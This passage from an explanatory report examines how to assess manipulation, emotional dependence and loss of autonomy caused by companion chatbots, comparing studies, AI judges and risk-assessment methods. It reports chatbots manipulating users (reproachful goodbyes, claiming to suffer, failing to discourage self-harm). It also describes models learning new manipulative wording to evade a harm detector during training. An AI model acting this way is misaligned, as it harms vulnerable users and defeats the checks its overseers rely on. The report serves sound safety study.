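A detector that predicted harm would be a useful warning, but the prediction wouldn't prove that the behaviours cause the harm, just as the link between heavy use and loneliness doesn't prove that one causes the other. To test that, a company could give a random half of its users a version trained to avoid the eight behaviours. If severe dependence affects one user in 1,000 a year and the new version halves that rate, the trial would need about 47,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. An app with 10 million users could run a trial that large, though a university would struggle to. The trial would also be easier to justify ethically than most experiments on harm, because it would remove a suspected hazard instead of adding one.

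In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, warm chatbots that simulated emotion and claimed experiences of their own did not measurably worsen users' mental health. This is a reason to doubt that these behaviours quickly harm typical adults.

In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for a link between emotional overreliance and harm in 114 transcripts donated by 110 adult users of Replika and Character.AI. Coders checked the users' messages for 14 signs of overreliance, such as letting the chatbot decide whether a feeling was justified, and looked for 35 kinds of harm. They found at least one sign in 72 transcripts but visible harm in only 12, so at least 60 of the 72 transcripts with a sign showed no visible harm.

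Signs and harms often occurred together, partly because their definitions overlap. The researchers count "emotional dependence" as a sign and "dependency" as a harm, so one message can easily be both. Transcripts also miss harms that users don't mention. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, an article on chatbots and mental health, notes that compulsive use, lost sleep and withdrawal from people can develop even when no message is overtly unsafe.

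### What other tests observe

Other researchers test how chatbots respond to vulnerable people. Real conversations are private and hard to obtain, so many use simulated users. Lindahl (2026) reports in *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship* that a team at Carnegie Mellon University is combining simulated users with court documents to look for early warning signs. For *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) started from 18 reported cases of severe harm, including suicides and psychotic episodes, and varied the simulated user's age, gender and income.

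The table compares the main studies by what they observe. They measure agreement with different statistics, all with a maximum of 1, so small differences between their agreement scores mean little.

| Study | What it observes | Size | Agreement | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | Real users' messages | 114 transcripts | 0.76 between human coders (median) | AI could detect 12 of 14 signs of overreliance |
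| Moore and colleagues | New replies to real chat histories | 589 histories from 18 people | 0.57 between AI judge and people | Every model showed some delusion-linked behaviour |
| Ren and colleagues | AI judges' ratings of real companion chats | 2,123 conversations, 20 judges | 0.59 between the judges' most common label and one person | Judges had most trouble with manipulation |
| Archiwaranguprok and colleagues | Replies to simulated users with scripted messages | 2,160 scenarios, 157,054 turns, 4 models | Not measured | 37% of rated replies made the situation worse |
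| Weilnhammer and colleagues | Replies to simulated users who adapt | 810 conversations, 9 chatbots | 0.49 between AI judge and clinicians | Concern rose during conversations and was highest for psychosis and mania |

In the studies that use AI judges, the judges' agreement with human raters is moderate at best. Weilnhammer and colleagues had 27 clinicians rate parts of the study's conversations. Two clinicians agreed with each other even less (0.41) than a clinician agreed with the AI judge. The judge is therefore about as good as a second clinician, but clinicians often disagree about what is concerning. Two AI judges from different companies agreed much more closely (0.91), which could mean that they are consistent or that they make the same mistakes.

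Short tests can make a chatbot look safer than it is. Moore and colleagues gave models excerpts of up to 20 messages from the harmed users' histories and examined the next reply. When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, the models failed to discourage self-harm 30.0% of the time, which rose to 41.1% when 350 earlier messages were added. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues had an AI judge rate each reply without seeing the earlier conversation, so the judge couldn't tell whether a kind reply was the first or one of many that encouraged the user to depend on the chatbot.

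Replaying old conversations may also fail to reproduce a chatbot's original behaviour. Moore and colleagues found delusional behaviour in 86% of the replies they checked in the original histories. GPT-4o had written most of the original replies, but when it was given the same histories again, the figure was 50%. Some fall was inevitable because the researchers had picked out the worst conversations. But the original chatbot may also have had instructions or memories of earlier chats that the test left out. The researchers warn that a good score doesn't show that a model is clinically safe.

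Simulated users can reveal which models respond worst. In the scenarios built from real cases, GPT-5 improved the situation in 87% of replies on average, compared with 26% for Euryale, a model popular for companionship and role-play. GPT-5 wrote the users' messages and a smaller version of it graded the replies, but bias in its favour probably doesn't explain such a large gap. All four models handled explicit depression better than hints of violence, and did worse at the first signs of distress than in most later stages.

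But failure rates in these tests don't measure how likely failures are in real use. Weilnhammer and colleagues instructed their simulated users to provoke unsafe replies, which most real users don't try to do. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) compared tests with real use of a chatbot built for mental health. In tests about suicide and self-harm, up to 11% of the chatbot's responses contained harmful content. In 20,000 real conversations, clinicians found no case of suicide risk where the chatbot failed to offer crisis resources, and three mentions of self-harm where it failed to intervene. The comparison is limited because most of the researchers work for the chatbot's maker and the deployed product had extra safeguards, but it still shows why an assessor shouldn't copy a rate from a hostile test into a risk matrix.

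### False alarms from role-play

Companion chatbots often describe actions, such as taking the user's hand, as stage directions. Akpinar and colleagues excluded role-play requests from their synthetic data. In Replika conversations, the AI judge working alone flagged 26.7% of replies for claiming a physical body. About 77% of the flagged replies contained actions written between asterisks, compared with 25% of the others, so the judge may have mistaken fiction for literal claims.

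Ren and colleagues found similar mistakes. In one harmless conversation, a user and a Replika acted out a scene in which a man drags the user away, and some AI judges classified it as physical aggression. Individual judges wrongly flagged between 3% and 90% of the harmless conversations. These rates probably overstate the problem in everyday chats, because the set included only conversations that at least four of six screening models had already flagged. The judge with the 3% rate isn't a good choice either, since it classified only about half of all the conversations correctly.

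Leaving role-play out, as Nguyen and colleagues did with 41 of their 155 transcripts, avoids these errors but can miss relevant behaviour. Fictional characters are a large part of what companion apps sell, and the lawsuit over Sewell Setzer's death concerns his attachment to one. A detector that ignored fiction would also miss cases where a chatbot treats a sincere user as a fellow storyteller. Moore and colleagues found a model that wrote in its reasoning that it shouldn't claim to be sentient, but that it could be "alive" within the story through the user's love.

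### Privacy and the cost of acting on a flag

Scanning only the chatbot's replies partly protects users' privacy, but a reply such as "I'm sorry your wife left you" reveals what the user wrote. Akpinar and colleagues recommend that companies encrypt the results, delete them when they are no longer needed, and never use them to judge individual users. They also advise against having staff routinely read real conversations to check the detector. Avoiding such reviews protects privacy but makes errors harder to find. The researchers discovered the role-play problem only when they looked at a new set of real conversations. A company could ask volunteers to share their chats for these checks, although volunteers may differ from other users.

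Monitoring users' messages is more intrusive than monitoring the chatbot's behaviour. Nguyen and colleagues warn that companies could keep the results as permanent profiles or use them to increase engagement. Users who show the most signs of dependence may also be the easiest to sell a subscription to.

A false alarm can do harm if the company responds by interrupting a relationship that the user finds supportive. Nguyen and colleagues therefore want companies to have stronger evidence before they take more drastic action. A few flags might justify a question such as "What do you think yourself?" but wouldn't justify cutting off access.

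### Training to the detector

Once a company rewards a model for avoiding flags, the number of flags becomes a worse measure of its behaviour. Suppose the companion app reinforces attachment in 1,000 of every million replies. A detector with a recall of 0.76 finds 760 of them. If training removes only those 760, the detector will flag none of the 240 that still reinforce attachment. The result could be worse if the model learns new wording. It might stop saying that it will be lonely and start saying that it has one more thing to tell the user, which could keep people in the app just as long. Similarly, in Google DeepMind's experiments on manipulation, a model that used far fewer manipulative techniques changed about as many minds on public policy.

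Benchmarks can fail in the same way. *CompanionSafe* (2026) tests AI companions for 13 categories of unsafe behaviour and trains a guard model to recognize the same 13. Such a guard could do very well on the benchmark and still miss a harm outside those categories. Weilnhammer and colleagues note that developers can tune their models to fixed test questions. The researchers instead use simulated users, which are harder to prepare for because they adapt to the chatbot's replies. But the simulation software and data are published, so a developer could still train on them.

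A company can reduce the problem by keeping some tests away from the people who train the model. For example, an outside team could label a fresh sample of replies every few months without telling the developers which wording it looked for. If the detector flagged 90% fewer replies but the outside team flagged only 20% fewer, the model would mostly have learned to avoid the detector. The outside team would still be measuring behaviour rather than harm, so the company would also have to ask users how they were.

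## What could repair or replace the matrix for these harms?

No single method can replace the risk matrix for manipulation, emotional dependence and loss of autonomy. Each alternative avoids some of the matrix's conditions, such as a countable event or a single severity scale, but needs data of its own:

| Method | What it fixes | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Bow-tie diagram | Shows missing safeguards without rating the harm | One clearly defined unwanted event |
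| System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) | Needs no countable harm or shared severity scale | Inside knowledge of how the company builds and runs the product |
| Probabilistic risk assessment | States the unit and the uncertainty | An estimated range for every step towards the harm |
| Dose-response studies and attributable cases | Handle gradual harm and supply a baseline | Exposure and health data on thousands of people, with a comparison group |
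| Disability weights | Put different illnesses on one severity scale | Surveys about states of health |
| Human-rights criteria | Rank harms, including lost autonomy, without one severity number | Judgements of gravity, numbers affected and reversibility |
| Psychosocial hazard management | Reduces exposure without predicting who will be hurt | Regular surveys of exposure |
| Limits on conduct | Need no outcome, baseline or complaint | Chat logs and a reliable detector |
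| Surveillance after release | Finds harm that nobody reports | Repeated surveys, including of former users |

### Tracing how a harm comes about

The bow-tie diagram by Fearnley and colleagues has toxic chatbot output in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. Between the output and each side are safeguards. One cause is that developers monitor the system too little, and one safeguard is more adversarial testing. The consequences are major and minor psychological harms, which the company tries to reduce by limiting how much people can interact with the chatbot. More detailed versions also list conditions that could make a safeguard fail.

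The diagram is useful even if nobody can estimate a likelihood, because it makes weak safeguards easy to spot. A limit on interactions, for instance, does little for someone already upset by the first message. But the method needs an event to put in the middle, such as "the chatbot pressures a user to stay", so it would not work for dependence that builds up over two years.

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) doesn't need such an event. The safety engineers Nancy Leveson and John Thomas developed it for complex systems, where accidents can happen without any single part failing. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon adapted STPA to AI in *From Silos to Systems* (2024) and tried it on a warning system for infections in premature babies, an insulin pump and image generators. They define a loss as the violation of something a stakeholder values, so for the insulin pump they could list loss of comfort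 and autonomy alongside death and injury.

An analyst applying STPA to the imaginary companion app would first list possible losses, such as a user's sleep, friendships and ability to make decisions alone. The analyst would then draw a diagram showing that the company controls the model through training, the model influences the user through its replies, and the company gets feedback from ratings, cancellations and hours of use.

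Next, the analyst asks how each action could be unsafe. The model might beg a user to stay, fail to offer a crisis line, offer it an hour too late, or keep up a romance after the user has asked to end it. Finally, the analyst looks for reasons why this could happen. Perhaps the company rewards the model for long conversations and gets no information about users' sleep, so it can't see the damage. Rismani and colleagues often found missing feedback in their own cases, mostly between teams of developers.

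STPA can also represent loss of autonomy. Rismani and colleagues point out that an AI assistant can change from something people control into something that controls them, for example when a hospital requires doctors to use the assistant's alerts. A user who asks the companion app what to do about every quarrel has voluntarily made a similar change. The analyst can record this change in the diagram without deciding whether the user is ill.

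STPA's main weakness is that it doesn't show how many people are harmed or which loss to deal with first. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on lessons from past disasters, reports Leveson's view that probability is unknowable, and warns that people may assume a system is safe because it has passed the analysis. STPA also requires time and access. For the insulin pump, Rismani met the researchers monthly for eight months. For *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022), Rismani and Shelby interviewed 30 industry practitioners and concluded that such methods could usefully structure work on social and ethical risks, but would be hard to fit into the fast pace of machine-learning companies.

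*A revised framework for the assessment of psychological safety in autonomous vehicles* (Sirgabsou, Hardin and colleagues, 2026) applies STPA to psychological harm in a self-driving car. In its example, a pedestrian and a dog emerge from between parked cars, and the car brakes so hard that its passenger fears a collision from behind. The losses include trust and the feeling of control, and the unsafe actions include braking abruptly and failing to explain why. The analysis required no injury statistics, and one sensible remedy it produced is for the car to tell the passenger what it has detected.

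But their last step gives each scenario a letter grade based on severity, probability and controllability, which brings back most of the matrix's problems. For example, they rate fear and anxiety as S3 when the cause is a loss of perceived safety and as S2 when the cause is unpredictability, although the passenger may be equally afraid in both cases. They also acknowledge that one scenario is a narrow test.

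Probabilistic risk assessment estimates likelihood. In a power network, for example, assessors can combine known failure rates for generators, transformers and breakers. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that a modern AI model doesn't divide easily into parts like these, so their scheme has to rely on rougher estimates.

Krisper would drop categories altogether. The assessor estimates a plausible range for each factor, and a computer draws values from those ranges thousands of times (a Monte Carlo simulation) to produce a curve showing how likely the total harm is to exceed any given amount.

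Suppose the companion app's maker estimates that 5,000 to 20,000 users become severely dependent each year, and that the app causes 40% to 80% of these cases. If every value in each range is equally likely, there is a 76% chance that the app causes more than 5,000 cases a year and a 22% chance of more than 10,000. But someone still has to define severe dependence, and exact percentages can make guesses look like measurements.

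### Measuring exposure and counting cases

Employers already manage psychological hazards that cause no identifiable event. *Assessing, mitigating and controlling psychosocial hazards* describes these as features of work that may impair health, usually more subtly than noise or chemicals do. Examples include heavy workloads, unclear roles and bullying. ISO 45003 (2021), the international guidance on managing these hazards, focuses on reducing exposure to them. For example, a hospital manager can shorten a 14-hour shift without first predicting which nurse will burn out.

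A company that makes a companion app could treat late-night notifications and reproachful messages when users say goodbye in the same way. This approach would suit gradual harms and users who differ in vulnerability, but the company would need to know which exposures matter most.

Taibi, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Managing psychosocial hazards in the workplace*, tried to answer this question for 7,242 employees of a German steel company. Employees rated how often they experienced each hazard, from 0 (never) to 100 (always), and answered questions about burnout, stress and general health. Each extra point of conflict between work and private life was associated with 0.202 more points of burnout on a 100-point scale, after adjustment for the other hazards and for characteristics such as age and type of work. People who often had such conflicts (75 points) therefore scored about 15 points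 higher on burnout than similar people who never did (margin of error 13.9 to 16.4).

Taibi and colleagues put these results in a grid of exposure levels and health outcomes. Each cell contains an estimated difference and its margin of error instead of a product of ranks. This repairs the matrix rather than replacing it, since the harm no longer has to be an event and the uncertainty is visible.

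The estimates are not probabilities of injury, however, and they don't establish cause. The survey collected all the answers at one point in time, and exhausted people may report more conflicts because they are exhausted. The results also link a heavier workload to better general health. It is more likely that healthier employees take on more work, or that overlap between the hazards distorted the estimate, than that a heavier workload improves health.

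A chatbot company could better estimate the harm a feature causes by randomly varying which users are exposed to it. Suppose it switches off messages that reproach users for leaving for 100,000 users and keeps them on for another 100,000. If 40 people in the first group and 100 in the second become severely dependent within a year, about 60 cases are attributable to the messages. The company can't tell which of the 100 people would have been fine without them. A court might need that information, but the company can decide to remove the feature without it.

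### Can a disability weight measure dependence?

Public health researchers compare the severity of illnesses using disability weights, which run from 0 for no loss of health to 1 for a state as bad as death. Multiplying a weight by the number of people affected and the years they live with the condition gives the years of healthy life lost. Unlike ranks, these weights can be meaningfully multiplied because they are meant to measure how much worse one condition is than another.

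The standard weights come from the Global Burden of Disease project, which has none for dependence on chatbots. Gambling is probably the closest well-studied comparison, since most people who gamble come to no serious harm and those who are harmed often have other problems too. The project has no weight for gambling either, but researchers have used two methods to estimate weights for it.

*A framework for indirect elicitation of the public health impact of gambling* (Browne, Rawat and colleagues, 2020) reports weights from an Australian study in which members of the public and experts judged descriptions of gamblers' lives. Some questions asked how much of their lifespan they would give up to avoid the condition. For *Benchmarking gambling screens to health-state utility*, Browne, Russell and colleagues (2022) instead asked 2,603 gamblers about their own health. They compared people with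 gambling problems to similar gamblers without them, and adjusted for drinking, smoking, drug use and mental illness.

| Group | Weight from descriptions | Weight from gamblers' own health |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk gamblers | 0.14 | 0.005 (could be zero) |
| Moderate-risk gamblers | 0.29 | 0.051 |
| Problem gamblers | 0.46 | 0.099 |

Suppose the companion app causes 6,000 cases of severe dependence, each as bad as problem gambling. For each year of dependence, these users lose 2,760 years of healthy life by the first method (6,000 × 0.46) and 594 by the second. If the 2 million slightly less confident users are as badly off as low-risk gamblers, they lose 280,000 years by the first method and 10,000 or possibly none by the second. The mild harm is therefore about 100 times as large as the severe harm by the first method, and about 17 times as large or possibly zero by the second.

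The second method is probably better for estimating the harm a product adds, because people who judge a description may compare it with perfect health, which few people have. But adjusting for mental illness could understate the harm, because gambling may have caused some of the illness. Even by this stricter method, about two-thirds of the total health loss fell on people outside the most severe group, so a company that counted only severe cases could miss most of the harm.

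Existing disability weights for mental illness would be a poor substitute. *Adolescent anxiety and depression*, a study of Dutch secondary school pupils, gives weights of 0.26 for depression without suicidal thoughts and 0.30 for depression with them. Most safety teams would think suicidal thoughts add far more than 0.04 to the severity, because they also care about the risk of death, which disability weights leave out. Salomon, Haagsma and colleagues (2015) also found in *Disability weights for the Global Burden of Disease 2013 study* that weights are sensitive to details in the description of a condition, so whoever writes the description of chatbot dependence will influence its weight.

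Loss of autonomy raises a deeper objection because it isn't an illness. According to *Global, regional, and national burden of 12 mental disorders in 204 countries*, the project gets its weights from surveys in which respondents read descriptions of two people and choose the "healthier" one. A cheerful, active woman who lets a chatbot choose her job, friends and opinions would probably seem as healthy as anyone else, so her loss of autonomy would get a weight close to zero.

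If researchers instead asked which of the two lives people would prefer, the answers would measure something other than health, and adding them to disability weights for depression would mix two scales. It is safer to use disability weights only for dependence that causes distress or impairs someone's life, and to report loss of autonomy separately.

### Human rights and limits on conduct

Human-rights assessments can include lost autonomy without calling it an illness. The UN's 2011 Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights define severity by how grave an impact is (scale), how many people it affects (scope) and how hard it is to put right. Under these principles, a company that can't address every impact at once should start with the most severe and those that delay would make irreversible.

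For the companion app, severe dependence is grave, affects relatively few people and is partly reversible. The loss of confidence is slight, widespread and probably easier to reverse. An assessor can record these facts separately with little data, and doing so avoids combining them in a misleading calculation. But the principles don't provide numerical levels, so two companies could reach different conclusions about the same app.

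Fixed limits on conduct need even less information about harm. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive always forbids certain sales tactics, such as telling a consumer that the trader's job or livelihood will be in danger if the consumer doesn't buy. An authority doesn't have to show that the customer felt guilty or lost money. The AI Act's ban on manipulation is harder to apply because of its significant-harm condition.

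A similar list for companion apps could forbid claiming to suffer when a user leaves, role-playing physical restraint after a goodbye, and telling users that their friends don't care about them. These rules work well for assessing manipulation because assessors can count breaches without knowing what happened to the user. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) labels replies this way. In one test conversation, a chatbot playing a therapist scoffed at a middle-aged man who had begun to express suicidal thoughts. The evaluation recorded 31 red flags there, 25 of them at the stage of suicidal thoughts.

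No company can guarantee that a language model will never break a rule, so a workable limit would require the company not to design or reward the forbidden conduct, and to keep the measured rate of that conduct below a ceiling. Choosing the ceiling is a value judgement, but it doesn't require estimating how many people will be hurt. These limits don't prevent harm from permitted conduct, such as years of pleasant conversation that gradually replace a user's friends.

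Surveillance after release can find some of that remaining harm. Suppose the company interviews 20,000 randomly chosen current and former users each year and expects 20 new cases of severe dependence, or one per 1,000 users. It commits in advance to investigate and to pause new features if it finds 30 or more. At the expected rate, it would find that many by chance in about 2% of years. If the true rate doubled, it would do so in about 95% of years. The company could still miss cases if the most dependent users refused an interview.

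### The companion app as a profile

A company could combine these methods in a profile that lists different kinds of evidence without adding them up. The profile below reuses the app's 10 million users and 100 million reproachful goodbyes a year, along with the simulation's uncertain estimates of severe dependence. Its other figures are also invented.

| Item | Estimate | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
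| Conduct breaches | 100 million reproachful goodbyes a year; the limit is 2 million | Strong: chat logs and a tested detector |
| Exposure | Ten per user on average, but 100 each for the 500,000 heaviest users | Strong: chat logs |
| Severe dependence caused by the app | 2,000 to 16,000 new cases a year | Moderate: user surveys and a rough baseline |
| Slight loss of confidence caused by the app | 0 to 2 million users | Weak: self-reports with no comparison group |
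| Other people affected | 2,000 to 32,000 close relatives, or one or two per severe case | Weak: a few interviews |
| Reversibility | Severe dependence lasts three years on average, and some friendships never recover; lost confidence probably returns with practice | Weak: short follow-up |

Suppose the company can make only one of two changes this quarter. It could retrain the model to cut reproachful goodbyes from 100 million a year to 1 million, or it could send heavy users a weekly message encouraging them to see friends, which it hopes will halve severe dependence.

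A company using the matrix would choose the weekly message, because halving severe dependence could move it from "occasional" to "remote" and lower its rating from "Serious" to "Medium". Retraining the model would not change any rating in the matrix, because a million reproachful goodbyes a year would still count as "frequent".

With the profile, the company would retrain the model first. The app exceeds a fixed limit fifty times over, the evidence is strong, and retraining would bring it within the limit. The goodbyes come first because the company has already decided that they are unacceptable, and because the benefit of the weekly message is unproven. This order doesn't mean that the goodbyes do more damage than severe dependence. The company could test the weekly message next quarter on a random half of its heavy users.

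In the matrix, the slight loss of confidence is rated "Medium", which puts it behind severe dependence, and the company might never return to it. In the profile, its range of zero to 2 million is a reason to pay for a study with a comparison group, since the study could show that the harm is very widespread or that there is none.

### Are profiles too hard to act on?

A manager with 50 hazards and six entries for each has 300 entries to read, and can emphasize whichever ones favour a product launch. Vei and colleagues want a single score for each type of harm because organizations can't address every risk at once and have to set priorities. Taibi and colleagues defend the grid because risk managers already know it, and employees, works councils and personnel departments can use it without statistical training.

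The company can answer much of this objection by setting decision rules before it sees the data. If the app exceeds a conduct limit, the company fixes that first. If a survey result crosses a set threshold, it pauses new features. It then addresses the remaining harms, starting with those that are severe and hard to reverse. Where the uncertainty is large enough to change a decision, it collects better evidence. These rules lead to an action, as the matrix's red and green cells do, and an outsider can check whether the company followed them.

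The order of the rules still depends on values. Someone who cares most about the total amount of harm might study the 2 million possible mild cases before doing anything about the goodbyes. A single score also depends on such choices, but they are harder to see once the company has built them into the score's weights.

It is also uncertain whether managers would make better decisions with a profile. Researchers could test this by giving some risk managers a matrix and others a profile of the same invented hazards, then comparing the safety measures they choose. Until someone runs that experiment, the case for profiles rests on the matrix's known errors, without evidence that people use profiles well.
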